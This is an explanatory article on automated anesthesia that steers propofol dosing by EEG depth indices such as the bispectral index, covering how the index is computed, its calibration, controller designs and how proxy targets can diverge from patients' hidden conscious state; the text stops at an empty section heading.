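# Automated anesthesia control by EEG depth monitors, and what it shows about optimizing proxies for hidden states

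## General anesthesia, depth monitors and feedback control

General anesthesia is a reversible condition that doctors induce with drugs so that a patient can undergo surgery. Brown, Lydic and Schiff (2010), in *General Anesthesia, Sleep, and Coma*, define it by four traits: unconsciousness, amnesia (no memory of the operation), analgesia (no response to pain) and akinesia (no movement), while breathing, circulation and body temperature stay stable. Nearly 60,000 patients a day receive it in the United States. An anesthetist can see whether the patient moves and ask the next day what the patient remembers, but cannot directly observe whether the patient is conscious. Many anesthetists therefore use a depth-of-anesthesia monitor, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the forehead and converts it into a number, usually between 0 and 100. Researchers have also connected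 these monitors to drug pumps, so that a computer adjusts the dose to hold the number at a target.

### The aims of anesthesia and the drugs that serve them

Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*, sort intravenous anesthesia drugs into hypnotics, which take away consciousness; analgesics, mostly opioids such as remifentanil, which dull pain; and neuromuscular blocking drugs, which paralyze the patient by interrupting signals from nerve to muscle. Propofol is the most common intravenous hypnotic. The patient may breathe an anesthetic vapor such as sevoflurane instead of propofol or in addition to it.

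This scheme has no separate class for amnesia, because the hypnotic usually produces it. The World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists (WFSA) notes in a tutorial that making a patient unconscious usually takes a higher dose than preventing memory formation. At doses in between, a patient can be awake and remember nothing afterwards.

Neuromuscular blocking drugs have no anesthetic effect. Anesthetists give them near the end of induction, the opening phase of an anesthetic, to make it easier to pass a breathing tube into the windpipe, and often again during maintenance, the long middle phase, to keep the patient still for the surgeon. Wang, Deeprose and colleagues (2013), in *Psychology in the operating theatre*, point out that a patient who receives enough of the paralyzing drug but too little of the hypnotic can be conscious and unable to move. The correct dose of hypnotic varies,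 because a patient needs more of it to stay unconscious when the surgery is more stimulating. A crude way to prevent awareness is to give every patient too much. According to Wang and colleagues, anesthetists often do this, which leads to more complications and, rarely, deaths.

### Why consciousness is a hidden state

Outside the operating room, a simple test for consciousness is to speak to the person and see whether they respond. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Practice advisory for intraoperative awareness and brain function monitoring* uses essentially this test, treating purposeful responses to voice or pain as the sign of consciousness, but warns that a neuromuscular blocking drug can abolish them. After that drug, an awake patient looks the same as an unconscious one. Patients who woke during surgery have described trying desperately to signal to the staff, without success.

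Asking patients afterwards does not solve the problem, since the hypnotic also interferes with memory. Many patients who receive the sedative midazolam for endoscopy stay awake and communicative throughout but remember nothing and assume they were unconscious. The same can happen under general anesthesia. Musizza and Ribaric (2010), in *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia*, describe patients who conversed by hand signals during an operation and later denied having been awake.

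The remaining signs are involuntary ones, such as heart rate, blood pressure, sweating, tears and pupil size. The literature disagrees, at least in tone, about how reliable they are. Brown and colleagues list them among the signs that clinicians use, and observe that heart rate and blood pressure can rise dramatically when the anesthetic is too weak for the surgery. Wang and colleagues argue, in effect, that anesthetists learn to trust such signs but that the evidence shows they should not. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Depth of anaesthesia monitoring*, a chapter of a British national audit of awareness during anesthesia, also calls heart rate, blood pressure and tears unreliable.

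Both positions can be right, because a rising pulse is mainly a response to painful stimulation rather than a sign of consciousness. The drug may also affect a patient's circulation more or less strongly than the brain. Many surgical patients take medicines that slow the heart or lower blood pressure, which makes the warning signs weaker. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*, a 2025 review, adds that patients have reported waking during operations in which neither sign appeared. A rising pulse is therefore a good reason to check the anesthetic, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the patient is unconscious.

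Consciousness in a paralyzed patient is a *hidden state*, a condition that one wants to control but cannot observe directly. A *readout* is a measurement used as evidence of a hidden state, such as a pulse or a number from a brain monitor.

### Connected, disconnected, remembered

Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, distinguish unconsciousness, in which the patient has no experience, from two conscious states. In *disconnected consciousness* the patient has experiences but does not perceive the surroundings, as in a dream. In *connected consciousness* the patient perceives the outside world and may hear a voice or feel the surgery. Only a connected patient can respond purposefully to a command. Pulling an arm away from a painful stimulus does not prove that a patient is connected, since an unconscious patient can do it by reflex.

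*Awareness with recall* means connected consciousness during surgery that the patient later remembers. It is rare, at about one or two cases per thousand general anesthetics according to the WFSA, but 43% of those patients develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Studies that count only remembered episodes miss every patient who was conscious during surgery but forgot it.

Dreaming under anesthesia is probably harmless. In *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, researchers gave healthy men one of the two drugs until they stopped responding. The men's reports resembled those of people woken from non-REM sleep, which contains a fair amount of experience. The doses produced moderate sedation, well short of surgical anesthesia, so the researchers only speculate that some surgical patients are in a similar state. They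 see no problem with this as long as the patient stays disconnected from the surroundings. On that view, anesthesia needs to prevent connected consciousness, or awareness of the surroundings, and a monitor could fail to distinguish dreaming from a complete lack of experience without harming the patient.

"Depth" may not be the right word for what the monitors measure. Bonhomme and colleagues object to it and would rather ask which elements of consciousness are present. Wang and colleagues keep the idea of a continuum, along which the senses fade one after another, with hearing commonly the last. Musizza and Ribaric report that for any given anesthetic, patients lose consciousness abruptly, over a less than 1.6-fold change in concentration. These accounts may be compatible, since brain activity could slow gradually while the patient loses contact with the surroundings within a narrow part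 of that decline. In that case, a smooth scale from 0 to 100 tracks the gradual decline, but the anesthetist wants to know when the patient loses contact.

### The isolated forearm technique

The isolated forearm technique keeps the paralyzing drug out of one arm so that an otherwise paralyzed patient can respond. Tunstall described it in 1977 for caesarean sections. In *Isolated forearm technique*, Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) pooled 22 studies in which about a third of the patients responded at some point. They describe the technique as the current gold standard for detecting consciousness in patients given neuromuscular blocking drugs.

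The protocol of the University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* study gives the steps in detail:

1. The anesthetist gives the hypnotic as usual. Before any paralyzing drug, someone inflates a blood pressure cuff on the forearm that has no drip in it, to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic pressure, so that blood cannot carry the drug into the hand.
2. The anesthetist gives the paralyzing drug. Just before the breathing tube goes in, an observer says the patient's name and asks for a squeeze of the hand.
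3. Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the observer starts a second set of commands, which lasts under two minutes. A patient who responds may get harder requests, such as two squeezes for pain.
4. A nerve-and-muscle monitor confirms that the hand could have moved. Without this check, a still hand might simply be a paralyzed one.
5. After 20 minutes the cuff comes down. If the patient needs more of the paralyzing drug later, the cuff goes up again first.

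The cuff is limited to 20 minutes because stopping the blood flow also starves the arm of oxygen. Critics have argued that this rules out the technique for long operations. *Memory of intraoperative events*, a 1995 letter to the *BMJ*, replies to one of them that monitoring can continue if the cuff is released after 20 minutes and re-inflated before the next dose of the paralyzing drug. Even then, monitoring is intermittent, and its timing depends on when the drug is given.

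A squeeze on command is strong evidence of connected consciousness, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the patient lacks it. Linassi and colleagues point out that a patient may hear the instruction and be too weak to carry it out. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* breaks a response into perceiving the command, being aroused enough to act on it, selecting the action and having a working path to the muscle. A missing squeeze does not show which of these failed. Musizza and Ribaric raise the possibility that some anesthetics block working memory near the threshold of unconsciousness, so that patients forget what to do before they can act. Counts of responders may therefore understate how many patients have connected consciousness. The technique cannot detect disconnected consciousness. It is also used mostly in research,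 and Wang and colleagues report that, in their experience, clinicians either have not heard of it or resist it.

### What the EEG looks like under propofol

The monitors instead use the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The EEG picks up the summed signals of large numbers of nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A mathematical procedure called the Fourier transform splits the recording into its component frequencies, which specialists group into bands: delta (up to 4 cycles per second, or hertz), theta (roughly 4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30).

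An awake person's EEG has small, fast waves, with an alpha rhythm of about 10 hertz standing out when the eyes are closed. Brown and colleagues describe how the EEG and behavior change as the dose of a drug such as propofol rises. A small dose makes the patient calm and easy to rouse. A slightly larger one can have the opposite of the intended effect, causing aimless movement, muddled speech and increased beta activity. Then the patient stops responding, beta activity falls, and larger, slower alpha and delta waves take over, strongest toward the front of the head. The trace now resembles that of deep sleep. At still higher doses, flat stretches alternate with bursts of activity, a pattern called burst suppression, and the flat stretches lengthen until the whole trace is flat. Surgeons usually operate when the patient is between the slow-wave stage and burst suppression. As the drug wears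 off, the patterns return in roughly the reverse order.

Depth monitors are possible because this sequence is regular, though some anesthetics, such as ketamine, do not follow it. The forehead electrodes also pick up the electrical activity of muscle, the electromyogram (EMG), which overlaps with the EEG at high frequencies.

A depth monitor's output is called a *processed-EEG index*. The most widely used is the bispectral index (BIS), which a proprietary algorithm computes from the forehead EEG. A BIS of 100 corresponds to a fully awake person and 0 to a flat EEG, and the recommended range for surgery is 40 to 60.

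### Closing the loop

A feedback loop, such as a home heating system with a thermostat, has four parts. The *sensor* measures something, and the *set point* is the value the user wants. The *controller* compares the two and works out a correction, which the *actuator* carries out. The actuator is a furnace in the house and a pump in the operating room. In automated anesthesia, the sensor is typically a BIS monitor, the set point is often 50, the controller is a computer program, and the pump delivers propofol. Such a device is called a *closed-loop controller*. Khodaei and colleagues stress that this differs little from ordinary practice, in which the anesthetist reads the monitor and adjusts the pump by hand. With automation, the anesthetist supervises the system instead.

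It also means that the loop corrects only what the sensor detects. If the set point is 50 and the index reads 50 in a patient who is awake, even a perfectly tuned controller will leave the dose unchanged.

Time is the other difficulty. Propofol enters the blood within seconds of the pump's stroke, but it needs longer to reach the brain and act there. Pharmacologists handle the delay with a model. They treat the body as a few connected compartments (blood and well-supplied organs, muscle, fat) and attach a small extra one for the place where the drug works. The concentration in this last compartment is the *effect-site concentration*, C_e. In the standard form of the model it follows the concentration in the blood plasma, C_p, according to

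dC_e/dt = k_e0 (C_p − C_e)

where k_e0 is a constant that sets how fast the brain catches up. After a single injection C_p jumps and then declines, while C_e climbs until the two are equal and declines after that. A controller that ignores the lag will keep adding drug while the previous dose is still on its way, and overshoot.

Nobody measures C_e during surgery. With a vapor, the anesthetist can measure the concentration in the patient's breath, but for an intravenous drug, the concentration shown on the screen is simulated, as Musizza and Ribaric note. Some pumps adjust the infusion to reach a chosen simulated concentration, a method called target-controlled infusion. This is control without feedback, since the calculation uses no measurements from the patient's brain, and patients differ considerably in how much drug they need. An EEG sensor is appealing because it measures the drug's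 effect on the individual patient.

Around 1950, Reginald Bickford at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota built a device that added up the electrical output of a patient's EEG and used the total to control the delivery of an anesthetic. In the 1980s, Helmut Schwilden and colleagues in Germany used a computer to control intravenous anesthetics by the median frequency of the EEG. The bispectral index reached the market in the 1990s and gave engineers a ready-made number to target. Most controllers since then have used it, with control rules ranging from the simple arithmetic of industrial regulators to programs that predict the patient's response several steps ahead.

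When a controller holds the index at 50, the index becomes a *proxy*, a readout used as the target in place of the hidden state. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In anesthesia, one can look for this failure directly as a *divergence*, a case where the readout indicates one state and the patient is in another. It is harder to establish whether steering by the index causes divergences or only leaves uncorrected the ones that already existed.

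## How the bispectral index is computed

Aspect Medical Systems, which brought the bispectral index to market, and Medtronic, which sells it today, have never published the full algorithm. Outsiders have pieced it together from partial disclosures, from hospital data and, since 2020, from software that the anesthesiologist Christopher Connor copied off a monitor's circuit board. Their accounts agree fairly well on the early steps but differ on the bispectral component, which gave the index its name.

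### From the forehead to a usable signal

*Bispectral Index and Other Processed Parameters of Electroencephalogram* (Nunes, Chaves and colleagues, 2012) describes the process as the field understood it before Connor's work. Four electrodes on the forehead and temple pick up one channel of EEG. The monitor amplifies the voltage and samples it at a fixed rate of more than twice the highest frequency of interest, because slower sampling would make a fast wave look like a slow one. It then cuts the recording into two-second epochs.

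Next the software removes artifacts, which are signals that do not come from the brain. An electric scalpel can overload the amplifier and make the EEG unrecoverable, so the software discards the epoch. It also discards epochs with eye movements. To remove the heartbeat, it compares each epoch with a template of the heart's electrical signal, cuts out whatever matches and fills the gap by interpolation. The monitor displays a signal quality score from 0 to 100 next to the BIS. According to *Making processed EEG work in perioperative practice* (Humphreys, 2024), a score below 50 means the signal is poor, and below 20 the monitor shows no BIS.

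Muscle is a harder problem. In conscious people, as Musizza and Ribaric point out, most of what scalp electrodes record between 30 and 100 Hz comes from muscle. The monitor estimates muscle activity separately, from the band between 70 and 110 Hz, and displays it in decibels:

EMG = 20 log₁₀ (amplitude / 0.01 µV)

An amplitude of one microvolt gives 40 dB. Under general anesthesia the value normally stays below 30 dB.

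### The four components

In the standard account, the monitor computes four quantities from the cleaned signal and weights them to produce the index.

The *burst suppression ratio* is the percentage of the last minute in which the EEG was flat, meaning its voltage stayed within 5 µV of zero for more than half a second. Slow baseline drift can push a flat stretch outside those limits, so a second measure, the *QUAZI suppression index*, detects suppression on top of slow waves.

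The *relative beta ratio* compares the power in two frequency bands:

beta ratio = log₁₀ (P₃₀₋₄₇ / P₁₁₋₂₀)

Here P is the power between the two frequencies in hertz. The monitor computes this power from a Fourier transform of each epoch. A ratio of −1.2 means the lower band has about 16 times as much power as the upper one.

The fourth component, *SynchFastSlow*, comes from the bispectrum, which measures whether waves of different frequencies keep a fixed timing relative to one another. For two frequencies f₁ and f₂ it is

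B(f₁, f₂) = | Σ X(f₁) X(f₂) X*(f₁ + f₂) |

where X(f) is a complex number that holds the amplitude and phase of the wave at frequency f in one epoch, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sum runs over many epochs. Take waves at 3, 10 and 13 Hz. If the 13 Hz wave keeps a constant phase relation to the other two, the products from successive epochs point the same way and add up to a large number. If the three waves are independent, the products mostly cancel. SynchFastSlow is the logarithm of the summed bispectrum from 0.5 to 47 Hz divided by the sum from 40 to 47 Hz.

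Nunes and colleagues write that the beta ratio influences the index most under light sedation, SynchFastSlow at surgical levels, and the two suppression measures in deep anesthesia. Kreuzer's *EEG Based Monitoring of General Anesthesia* (2017) cites earlier work in which the beta ratio alone separated conscious from unconscious patients better than either SynchFastSlow or the combined index.

### Smoothing and delay

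The monitor recalculates the index every half second from overlapping epochs and refreshes the display every second. The displayed value is an average over the last 10, 15 or 30 seconds, depending on the setting. A longer window makes the value steadier but slower to respond to changes. For the 15-second window, Nunes and colleagues calculate a delay of 7.5 seconds, which is the average age of the data in the window.

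In practice the delay is longer. The German review *Das prozessierte EEG zur personalisierten Dosierung von Anästhetika während Allgemeinanästhesie* (Lersch, Zingg and colleagues, 2023) gives 20 to 60 seconds. In 45 patients, during induction with propofol and remifentanil, the index lagged its predicted course by 30 seconds on average, with wide variation. The smoothing window explains only part of this delay, since the suppression ratio is calculated over a full minute. When the index is used to control a pump, this delay adds to the time propofol takes to reach the brain.

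### Fitting the index to sedated volunteers

The company collected EEG from people in known states and used regression to find the weighted combination of features that best predicted those states. According to *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2019), the first version, from 1992, predicted whether a patient would move at the surgeon's first cut. Movement was a poor target because opioids suppress it at doses that hardly change the EEG, so later versions targeted sedation instead.

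For version 3.0, the developers picked 215 cases from a database of more than 600. These gave them 1,223 stretches of EEG, about 33 hours in all, each with a clinical rating of how sedated the person was at the time. The drugs were propofol, midazolam, the vapor isoflurane and the barbiturate thiopental, with varying amounts of opioid and nitrous oxide. The developers computed a large set of candidate features, kept the ones that tracked sedation best, and combined them:

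index = c + a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + a₃F₃

F₁ relates very slow activity (under 1 Hz) to very fast activity (40 to 47 Hz), F₂ relates the middle band (11 to 20 Hz) to the same fast band, and F₃ is the degree of suppression. The company kept the constant c and the weights a₁ to a₃ secret.

Seventy of the 215 cases came from a calibration study that related index values to states of consciousness. Researchers at four institutions gave 72 healthy volunteers propofol, midazolam, isoflurane or the opioid alfentanil, one drug per person. They changed the dose in steps and waited at each step for the concentration to settle. They then recorded the index, presented a word or picture to remember, and tried to get a response, first by speaking and eventually by shaking the volunteer or squeezing the shoulder muscle. They counted anyone who did not respond to speech as unconscious.

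Half of the volunteers were unconscious at an index of 67 and 95% at 50, with propofol, midazolam and isoflurane pooled. These figures come from the study's summary; its detailed results for version 3.0 give 65 and 51. Memory failed at lighter sedation, with half of the volunteers unable to recall or recognize the test item at 86 and 95% at 64. One man who did not react even to the shoulder squeeze, at an index of 35, later correctly picked the word "snake" from a list, but the researchers assume that he guessed.

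The index distinguished conscious from unconscious volunteers well. Given one reading from each, it ranked them correctly with a probability of 0.885 for midazolam and 0.976 for propofol, where 0.5 would be chance. For propofol, it also tracked responsiveness more closely than the drug's measured blood concentration did.

The researchers left the alfentanil group out of the pooled curve because no volunteer lost consciousness at any dose, and volunteers remembered the test item in 38 of 40 assessments. The published thresholds therefore describe three hypnotics, each given alone. During an operation, patients usually receive a hypnotic and an opioid together, and they also undergo surgical stimulation.

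The company fitted version 3.0 partly to the same volunteers on whom the researchers evaluated it. This overlap seems to have had little effect on the results, because an earlier version, which ran live during the study, correlated with responsiveness about equally well. A bigger limitation is that the volunteers were not paralyzed, so the calibration applies to paralyzed patients only if paralysis doesn't change the index. Even if the calibration is accurate, with 95% of people unconscious at an index of 50, one person in twenty still responds to speech at the value that controllers often use as their set point.

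### Rebuilding the formula from hospital data

Lee and colleagues tried to recover the formula from the monitor's output. They used recordings from 5,427 patients at Seoul National University Hospital, with more than 31 million data points of good signal quality, and held back a fifth of the patients for testing. When they plotted how often each BIS value occurred, the counts changed abruptly at 41, 61 and 78. They interpreted these breaks as points where the algorithm switches equations, and added a boundary at 21 from earlier research.

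A decision tree, a machine-learning method that sorts data by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, then assigned each data point to one of the five ranges. Its inputs were the suppression ratio, the beta ratio, the EMG and the *spectral edge frequency*, the frequency below which 95% of the EEG's power lies. The tree works as follows:

1. If the suppression ratio is above 49.8%, the index is at most 21.
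2. Otherwise, if the EMG is below 34.2 dB and the spectral edge is below 20.2 Hz, the index lies between 21 and 61. If either value is higher, the index is above 61.
3. Between 21 and 61, the index is at most 41 if the suppression ratio exceeds 2.1% or the spectral edge is below 14.8 Hz.
4. Above 61, the index is at most 78 if the beta ratio is below −0.7.

Each range has its own linear equation. To get the index, one multiplies each measurement by its coefficient and adds the constant.

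| BIS range | Suppression ratio (%) | Spectral edge (Hz) | Beta ratio | EMG (dB) | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–21 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 42.1 |
| 21–41 | −0.42 | 0.91 | 3.06 | 0.04 | 29.9 |
| 41–61 | −3.01 | 3.84 | −8.70 | 0.96 | −57.6 |
| 61–78 | −1.43 | 2.55 | 4.26 | 0.41 | 5.3 |
| 78–98 | −1.97 | 0.88 | 7.89 | −0.07 | 65.2 |

In the test patients the median absolute error was 4.1 points. The tree was weakest at the 41 boundary, where it sorted 80% of the data points correctly. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the missing QUAZI index, whose exact formula they did not have.

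The beta ratio has a negative coefficient when the index is between 41 and 61 and a positive one above 61, so the same change in the EEG can raise the index in one range and lower it in the other. The sign probably changes because many anesthetics increase beta waves at light doses, which lowers the ratio as the patient gets closer to waking.

### A worked example

Suppose that a patient has no burst suppression, a spectral edge of 18 Hz, a beta ratio of −1.2 and an EMG of 28 dB. The tree puts this patient in the 41–61 range, and the equation gives

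(3.84 × 18) + (−8.70 × −1.2) + (0.96 × 28) − 57.6 = 48.8

That is almost exactly in the middle of the recommended range for surgery. Now let the EMG rise to 40 dB and leave everything else alone. The EMG is now above 34.2 dB, so the tree moves the patient to the upper branch, and because the beta ratio is below −0.7, the 61–78 equation applies:

(2.55 × 18) + (4.26 × −1.2) + (0.41 × 40) + 5.3 = 62.5

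The index has risen from about 49 to about 62 with no change in the EEG measurements, as the muscle signal (EMG) rose from 0.25 to 1 microvolt. An anesthetist who relied on the index alone would give more hypnotic. Neuromuscular blocking drugs lower the EMG, so researchers have given them to awake volunteers to see how far the index falls.

These values come from a reconstruction, and a real monitor might well show somewhat different ones. Part of the rise is a jump of about five points at 34.2 dB, where the calculation switches from one equation to the other, and the jump may come from the tree's sharp thresholds. The example also holds the beta ratio fixed, whereas real muscle activity would spill into the 30 to 47 Hz band and raise the ratio. But the effect also occurs in practice. Lee and colleagues show a recording from an operation in which a burst of muscle activity sends the displayed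 BIS above 60.

The paper also suggests that a high BIS with a spectral edge below 20.2 Hz and an EMG above 34.2 dB can be used to rule out awareness. Its data cannot support that, because the recordings contain no information about whether any patient was conscious. The model predicts what the monitor will display and has never been checked against the patients' actual state.

### Inside the monitor

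*A Forensic Disassembly of the BIS Monitor* (2020) describes how Connor took apart an A-2000, an older BIS monitor, after some of the key patents had expired. He retrieved the program directly from the motherboard through debugging connections that the designers had left in place, then built an emulator to run it on an ordinary computer. Adding random noise to an EEG raised the emulated index and made it vary less.

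To work out what the code did, Connor (2022), in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, ran it on recordings from 12 surgical patients, watched its parts execute and rewrote them in a readable programming language. The resulting program, ibis, produces values practically indistinguishable from the monitor's, with a correlation of 0.997 and an average difference of a quarter of a point. A simplified version, openibis, has only 64 lines and correlates at 0.94. Its individual values scatter much more widely around the monitor's, so openibis is better for understanding the index than for replacing it.

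Connor found that the score's most important components rely on the low gamma band, the fast activity just above beta. He also found that the score "does not appear to depend on a bispectral index at all". Lee and colleagues already had doubts about SynchFastSlow because it takes a lot of computing power and the monitor never outputs it.

Humphreys describes the program as mixing three scores. One, for general anesthesia, compares the power between 40 and 47 Hz with the power across the whole spectrum. Another compares the 11 to 20 Hz band with the 30 to 47 Hz band, much like the beta ratio. The third measures burst suppression. The lowest score generally dominates, and the scores' changing weights help explain why the index lags differently when patients lose consciousness and when they wake up. The standard account had the right frequency bands, but the program compares plain power where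 the textbooks described phase coupling.

Once the suppression ratio reaches 50%, the index equals 50 minus half the ratio, which gives 25 at 50% suppression and 0 for a flat EEG. Lee's equation gives 21 and 0 at the same points. Schuller's *Counting the waves* puts the BIS at 50% suppression under propofol in the low 20s, so the two versions are close enough for practical purposes. Humphreys also mentions a bug in the separate spectral edge display, which shows 30 Hz, the top of its range, after three minutes of flat EEG.

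Connor's evidence should count for more than the earlier descriptions because it comes from the program itself. The main reservation is that the A-2000 is an old monitor. The emulator's output correlated at 0.94 with that of a modern monitor, about as well as official versions of the software correlate with one another, so the newer algorithm is probably similar but not identical. As late as January 2026, *Trance states during a mind–body intervention monitored by BIS* still listed bispectral analysis among the index's components and called the exact weighting unknown.

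### What the number is, and how other indices differ

The bispectral index statistically summarizes signals that correlated with sedation in the data the company used to fit it. Some of those signals come from the brain and some from muscle, as Lersch and colleagues note in explaining Connor's result. No part of the formula represents consciousness itself, so the index works in a new patient to the extent that those correlations still hold, and they can fail with a drug such as ketamine.

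The index also responds unevenly to dose. Lersch and colleagues describe a curve that is steep around the loss of consciousness, nearly flat over a wide range of higher doses, and steep again once burst suppression begins. A ten-point drop can therefore mean a small or large change in dose. On the flat part of the curve, an anesthetist can see a change in dose in the raw EEG while the index barely moves.

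Other monitors produce a similar-looking number by different means. GE's Entropy module measures how evenly the EEG's power is spread over its frequencies:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

where pᵢ is the share of the total power at frequency i and N is the number of frequencies. H is 1 if every frequency has equal power and 0 if a single frequency has all of it. Awake EEG is irregular and scores high. The module displays two values, *state entropy* for 0.8 to 32 Hz and *response entropy* for 0.8 to 47 Hz. The wider band takes in more facial muscle activity and reacts within two seconds. GE has published more of its method than its competitors have. State entropy has the same target range as the BIS, yet Lersch and colleagues report only moderate agreement between the two.

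Narcotrend's developers took EEG recordings that people had sorted by eye into stages borrowed from sleep research, from A (awake) to F (burst suppression), and built a function to reproduce that sorting. The BIS developers instead fitted their index to ratings of sedation.

Engineers developed the wavelet index, WAV-CNS, with automatic control in mind. It breaks the EEG into wavelets, short wave packets that capture both frequency and timing, and compares the fast components with two references, an awake EEG and a flat one. Its smoothing filter is simple and known, so a control engineer can account for the filter's delay when designing the controller. But the index relies on the gamma band, so it has the same difficulty with muscle activity.

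## Controllers that hold the index at a target

Many controllers that adjust anesthesia based on the bispectral index use *proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control*, a rule from industrial engineering. Factories use it to hold a furnace at a set temperature or the liquid in a tank at a set level.

### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

The controller starts from the error e, which is the displayed index minus the set point. With a set point of 50, an index of 58 gives an error of +8, meaning that the patient reads as too lightly anesthetized. The rule turns the error into a dose:

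dose(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I ∫ e(t) dt + K_D de(t)/dt

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains, and they set how strongly the controller reacts.

The proportional term responds to the current error, and on its own it usually leaves some error behind. For example, an invented patient's index might settle at 95 − 10c, where c is the concentration of propofol in the brain in micrograms per milliliter (µg/ml). The controller's target is 50. It starts from 4.0 µg/ml and adds 0.1 µg/ml for every point the index is above the target. At 4.0 µg/ml the index would be 55, so the controller adds drug, the index falls, and the correction shrinks along with the error. The index settles at 52.5, with a concentration of 4.25 µg/ml. It can't settle closer to 50 because that would take more drug, and the controller gives less as the error shrinks.

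The integral term adds up past errors. While the display stays at 52.5, the sum and the dose keep growing, until the concentration reaches 4.5 µg/ml and the error is zero. A controller with integral action therefore brings the index all the way to the set point, whatever dose that takes.

The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the index climbs from 48 to 54 within seconds of the first cut, this term adds drug before the error becomes large. It also reacts to noise in the index, so engineers keep its gain modest.

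Delay limits how high the gains can be set. Because both the index and propofol's effect lag, the controller always works from old information. If the gains are too high, it overshoots. The index drops well below 50, the controller cuts the dose too far, and the index swings back up. If the gains are too low, the patient may stay lightly anesthetized for minutes after a painful stimulus.

### Liu's dual-loop controller

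Ngai Liu, an anesthesiologist at the Hôpital Foch near Paris, and his colleagues built a controller that has since run in several trials. Their 2006 version adjusted only propofol, and the anesthetist set the opioid remifentanil by hand. The later version runs both drugs from the one BIS signal. Liu, Le Guen and colleagues (2014), in *Nitrous oxide does not produce a clinically important sparing effect*, describe its settings, having used it to measure how much anesthetic that gas saves. The controller chooses a target concentration for each drug, and a target-controlled infusion program works out the pump rates. It follows these rules:

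1. It uses the monitor's data only if the signal quality score is above 50%.
2. It subtracts the set point of 50 from the index.
3. If the error is small, it changes only remifentanil. If the error passes a threshold, it changes propofol as well.
4. After changing a drug, it waits at least as long as that drug takes to reach its peak effect. The wait is shorter for remifentanil, so remifentanil changes more often.
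5. While the index is above 60, it strengthens the correction every five seconds according to how fast the error is changing.
6. If it has raised remifentanil more than three times in a row, it raises propofol too.
7. It keeps propofol between 1.3 and 5 µg/ml and remifentanil between 3 and 12 nanograms per milliliter, unless the anesthetist changes the limits.

The third rule responds to a small rise in the index with a painkiller. *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020), which used the same controller, explains that the controller assumes changes in the index during surgery come from changes in painful stimulation. A painkiller is sensible if the surgeon has just started pulling on tissue, but it is the wrong drug if the patient is slowly waking, since opioid alone left every volunteer in the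 BIS calibration study conscious. The sixth rule looks like a safeguard against this error, because three failed doses of painkiller suggest that pain is not the problem.

The signal quality check in the first rule screens out noisy recordings, but it cannot detect a clean recording that gives a misleading index.

The concentration limits are the only part of the design that restrains the controller independently of the index. Anesthetists could change them when the index stayed below 40, and they lowered the propofol minimum in about a third of patients who breathed no nitrous oxide. Liu and colleagues also excluded 26 of 667 patients from their analysis because the index stayed too low even when the controller had cut propofol to the minimum. One such patient spent only 26% of the operation with an index between 40 and 60. The exclusion makes sense for a study of drug consumption, because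 the controller was no longer setting the dose. But it also removed the patients in whom the dose and the index disagreed most, and a low index at a low dose can mean either that the patient is very sensitive to the drug or that the reading is misleading.

*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) describes AsisTIVA, a Japanese system that fits an S-shaped curve to each patient's own pairs of propofol concentration and BIS, beginning before the patient loses consciousness. The system then targets the concentration that should give a BIS of 45. When a poor signal or too much muscle activity makes the BIS unreliable, it gradually raises the propofol target, erring toward deep anesthesia. It also has a minimum propofol concentration, 1.4 µg/ml for patients under 80, to keep a falsely low reading from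 waking the patient. One patient stayed at that minimum with the BIS below its target range for much of the operation. Nagata and colleagues consider this the safety mechanism working as intended, though it lowered the patient's score for time on target.

### Scoring a controller

Trials of these systems report much the same set of measures. Yu Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, whose group in China is separate from the French one, give the formulas. They all start from the *performance error*, which is the index's distance from the set point as a percentage of the set point:

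PE = 100 × (BIS − set point) / set point

Suppose the set point is 50 and the monitor gives five readings during an operation: 38, 44, 46, 48 and 52. The performance errors are −24%, −12%, −8%, −4% and +4%.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time on target | Share of readings from 40 to 60 | 80% |
| Median performance error (MDPE) | Median of the errors, sign included | −8% |
| Median absolute performance error (MDAPE) | Median of the errors, sign ignored | 8% |
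| Wobble | Median distance of the errors from the MDPE | 4% |
| Global score | (MDAPE + wobble) / time on target | (8 + 4) / 0.80 = 15 |

The MDPE shows whether the index ran high or low overall, and here it ran low. Wobble measures how much the index varied around its own typical value. A patient whose index stayed at 35 would have a wobble of zero and an MDAPE of 30%. Lower global scores are better.

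All of these measures are calculated from the index alone. If the monitor read 15 points too high for the whole operation, a controller that held the false reading at 50 would still score well.

*Technical and clinical evaluation of a closed loop TIVA system* (Castellanos Peñaranda, Casas Arroyave and colleagues, 2020) traces the error measures used in closed-loop anesthesia to Varvel and colleagues, who recommended them in 1992 for computer-controlled infusion pumps. For those pumps, the error was the gap between the concentration the pump's model predicted and the concentration a laboratory measured in the patient's blood, so the blood test was an independent check on the pump. In closed-loop anesthesia, the index replaced the blood test, but the controller already uses the index to choose the dose, so the index can't check the controller independently.

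### Trials against manual control

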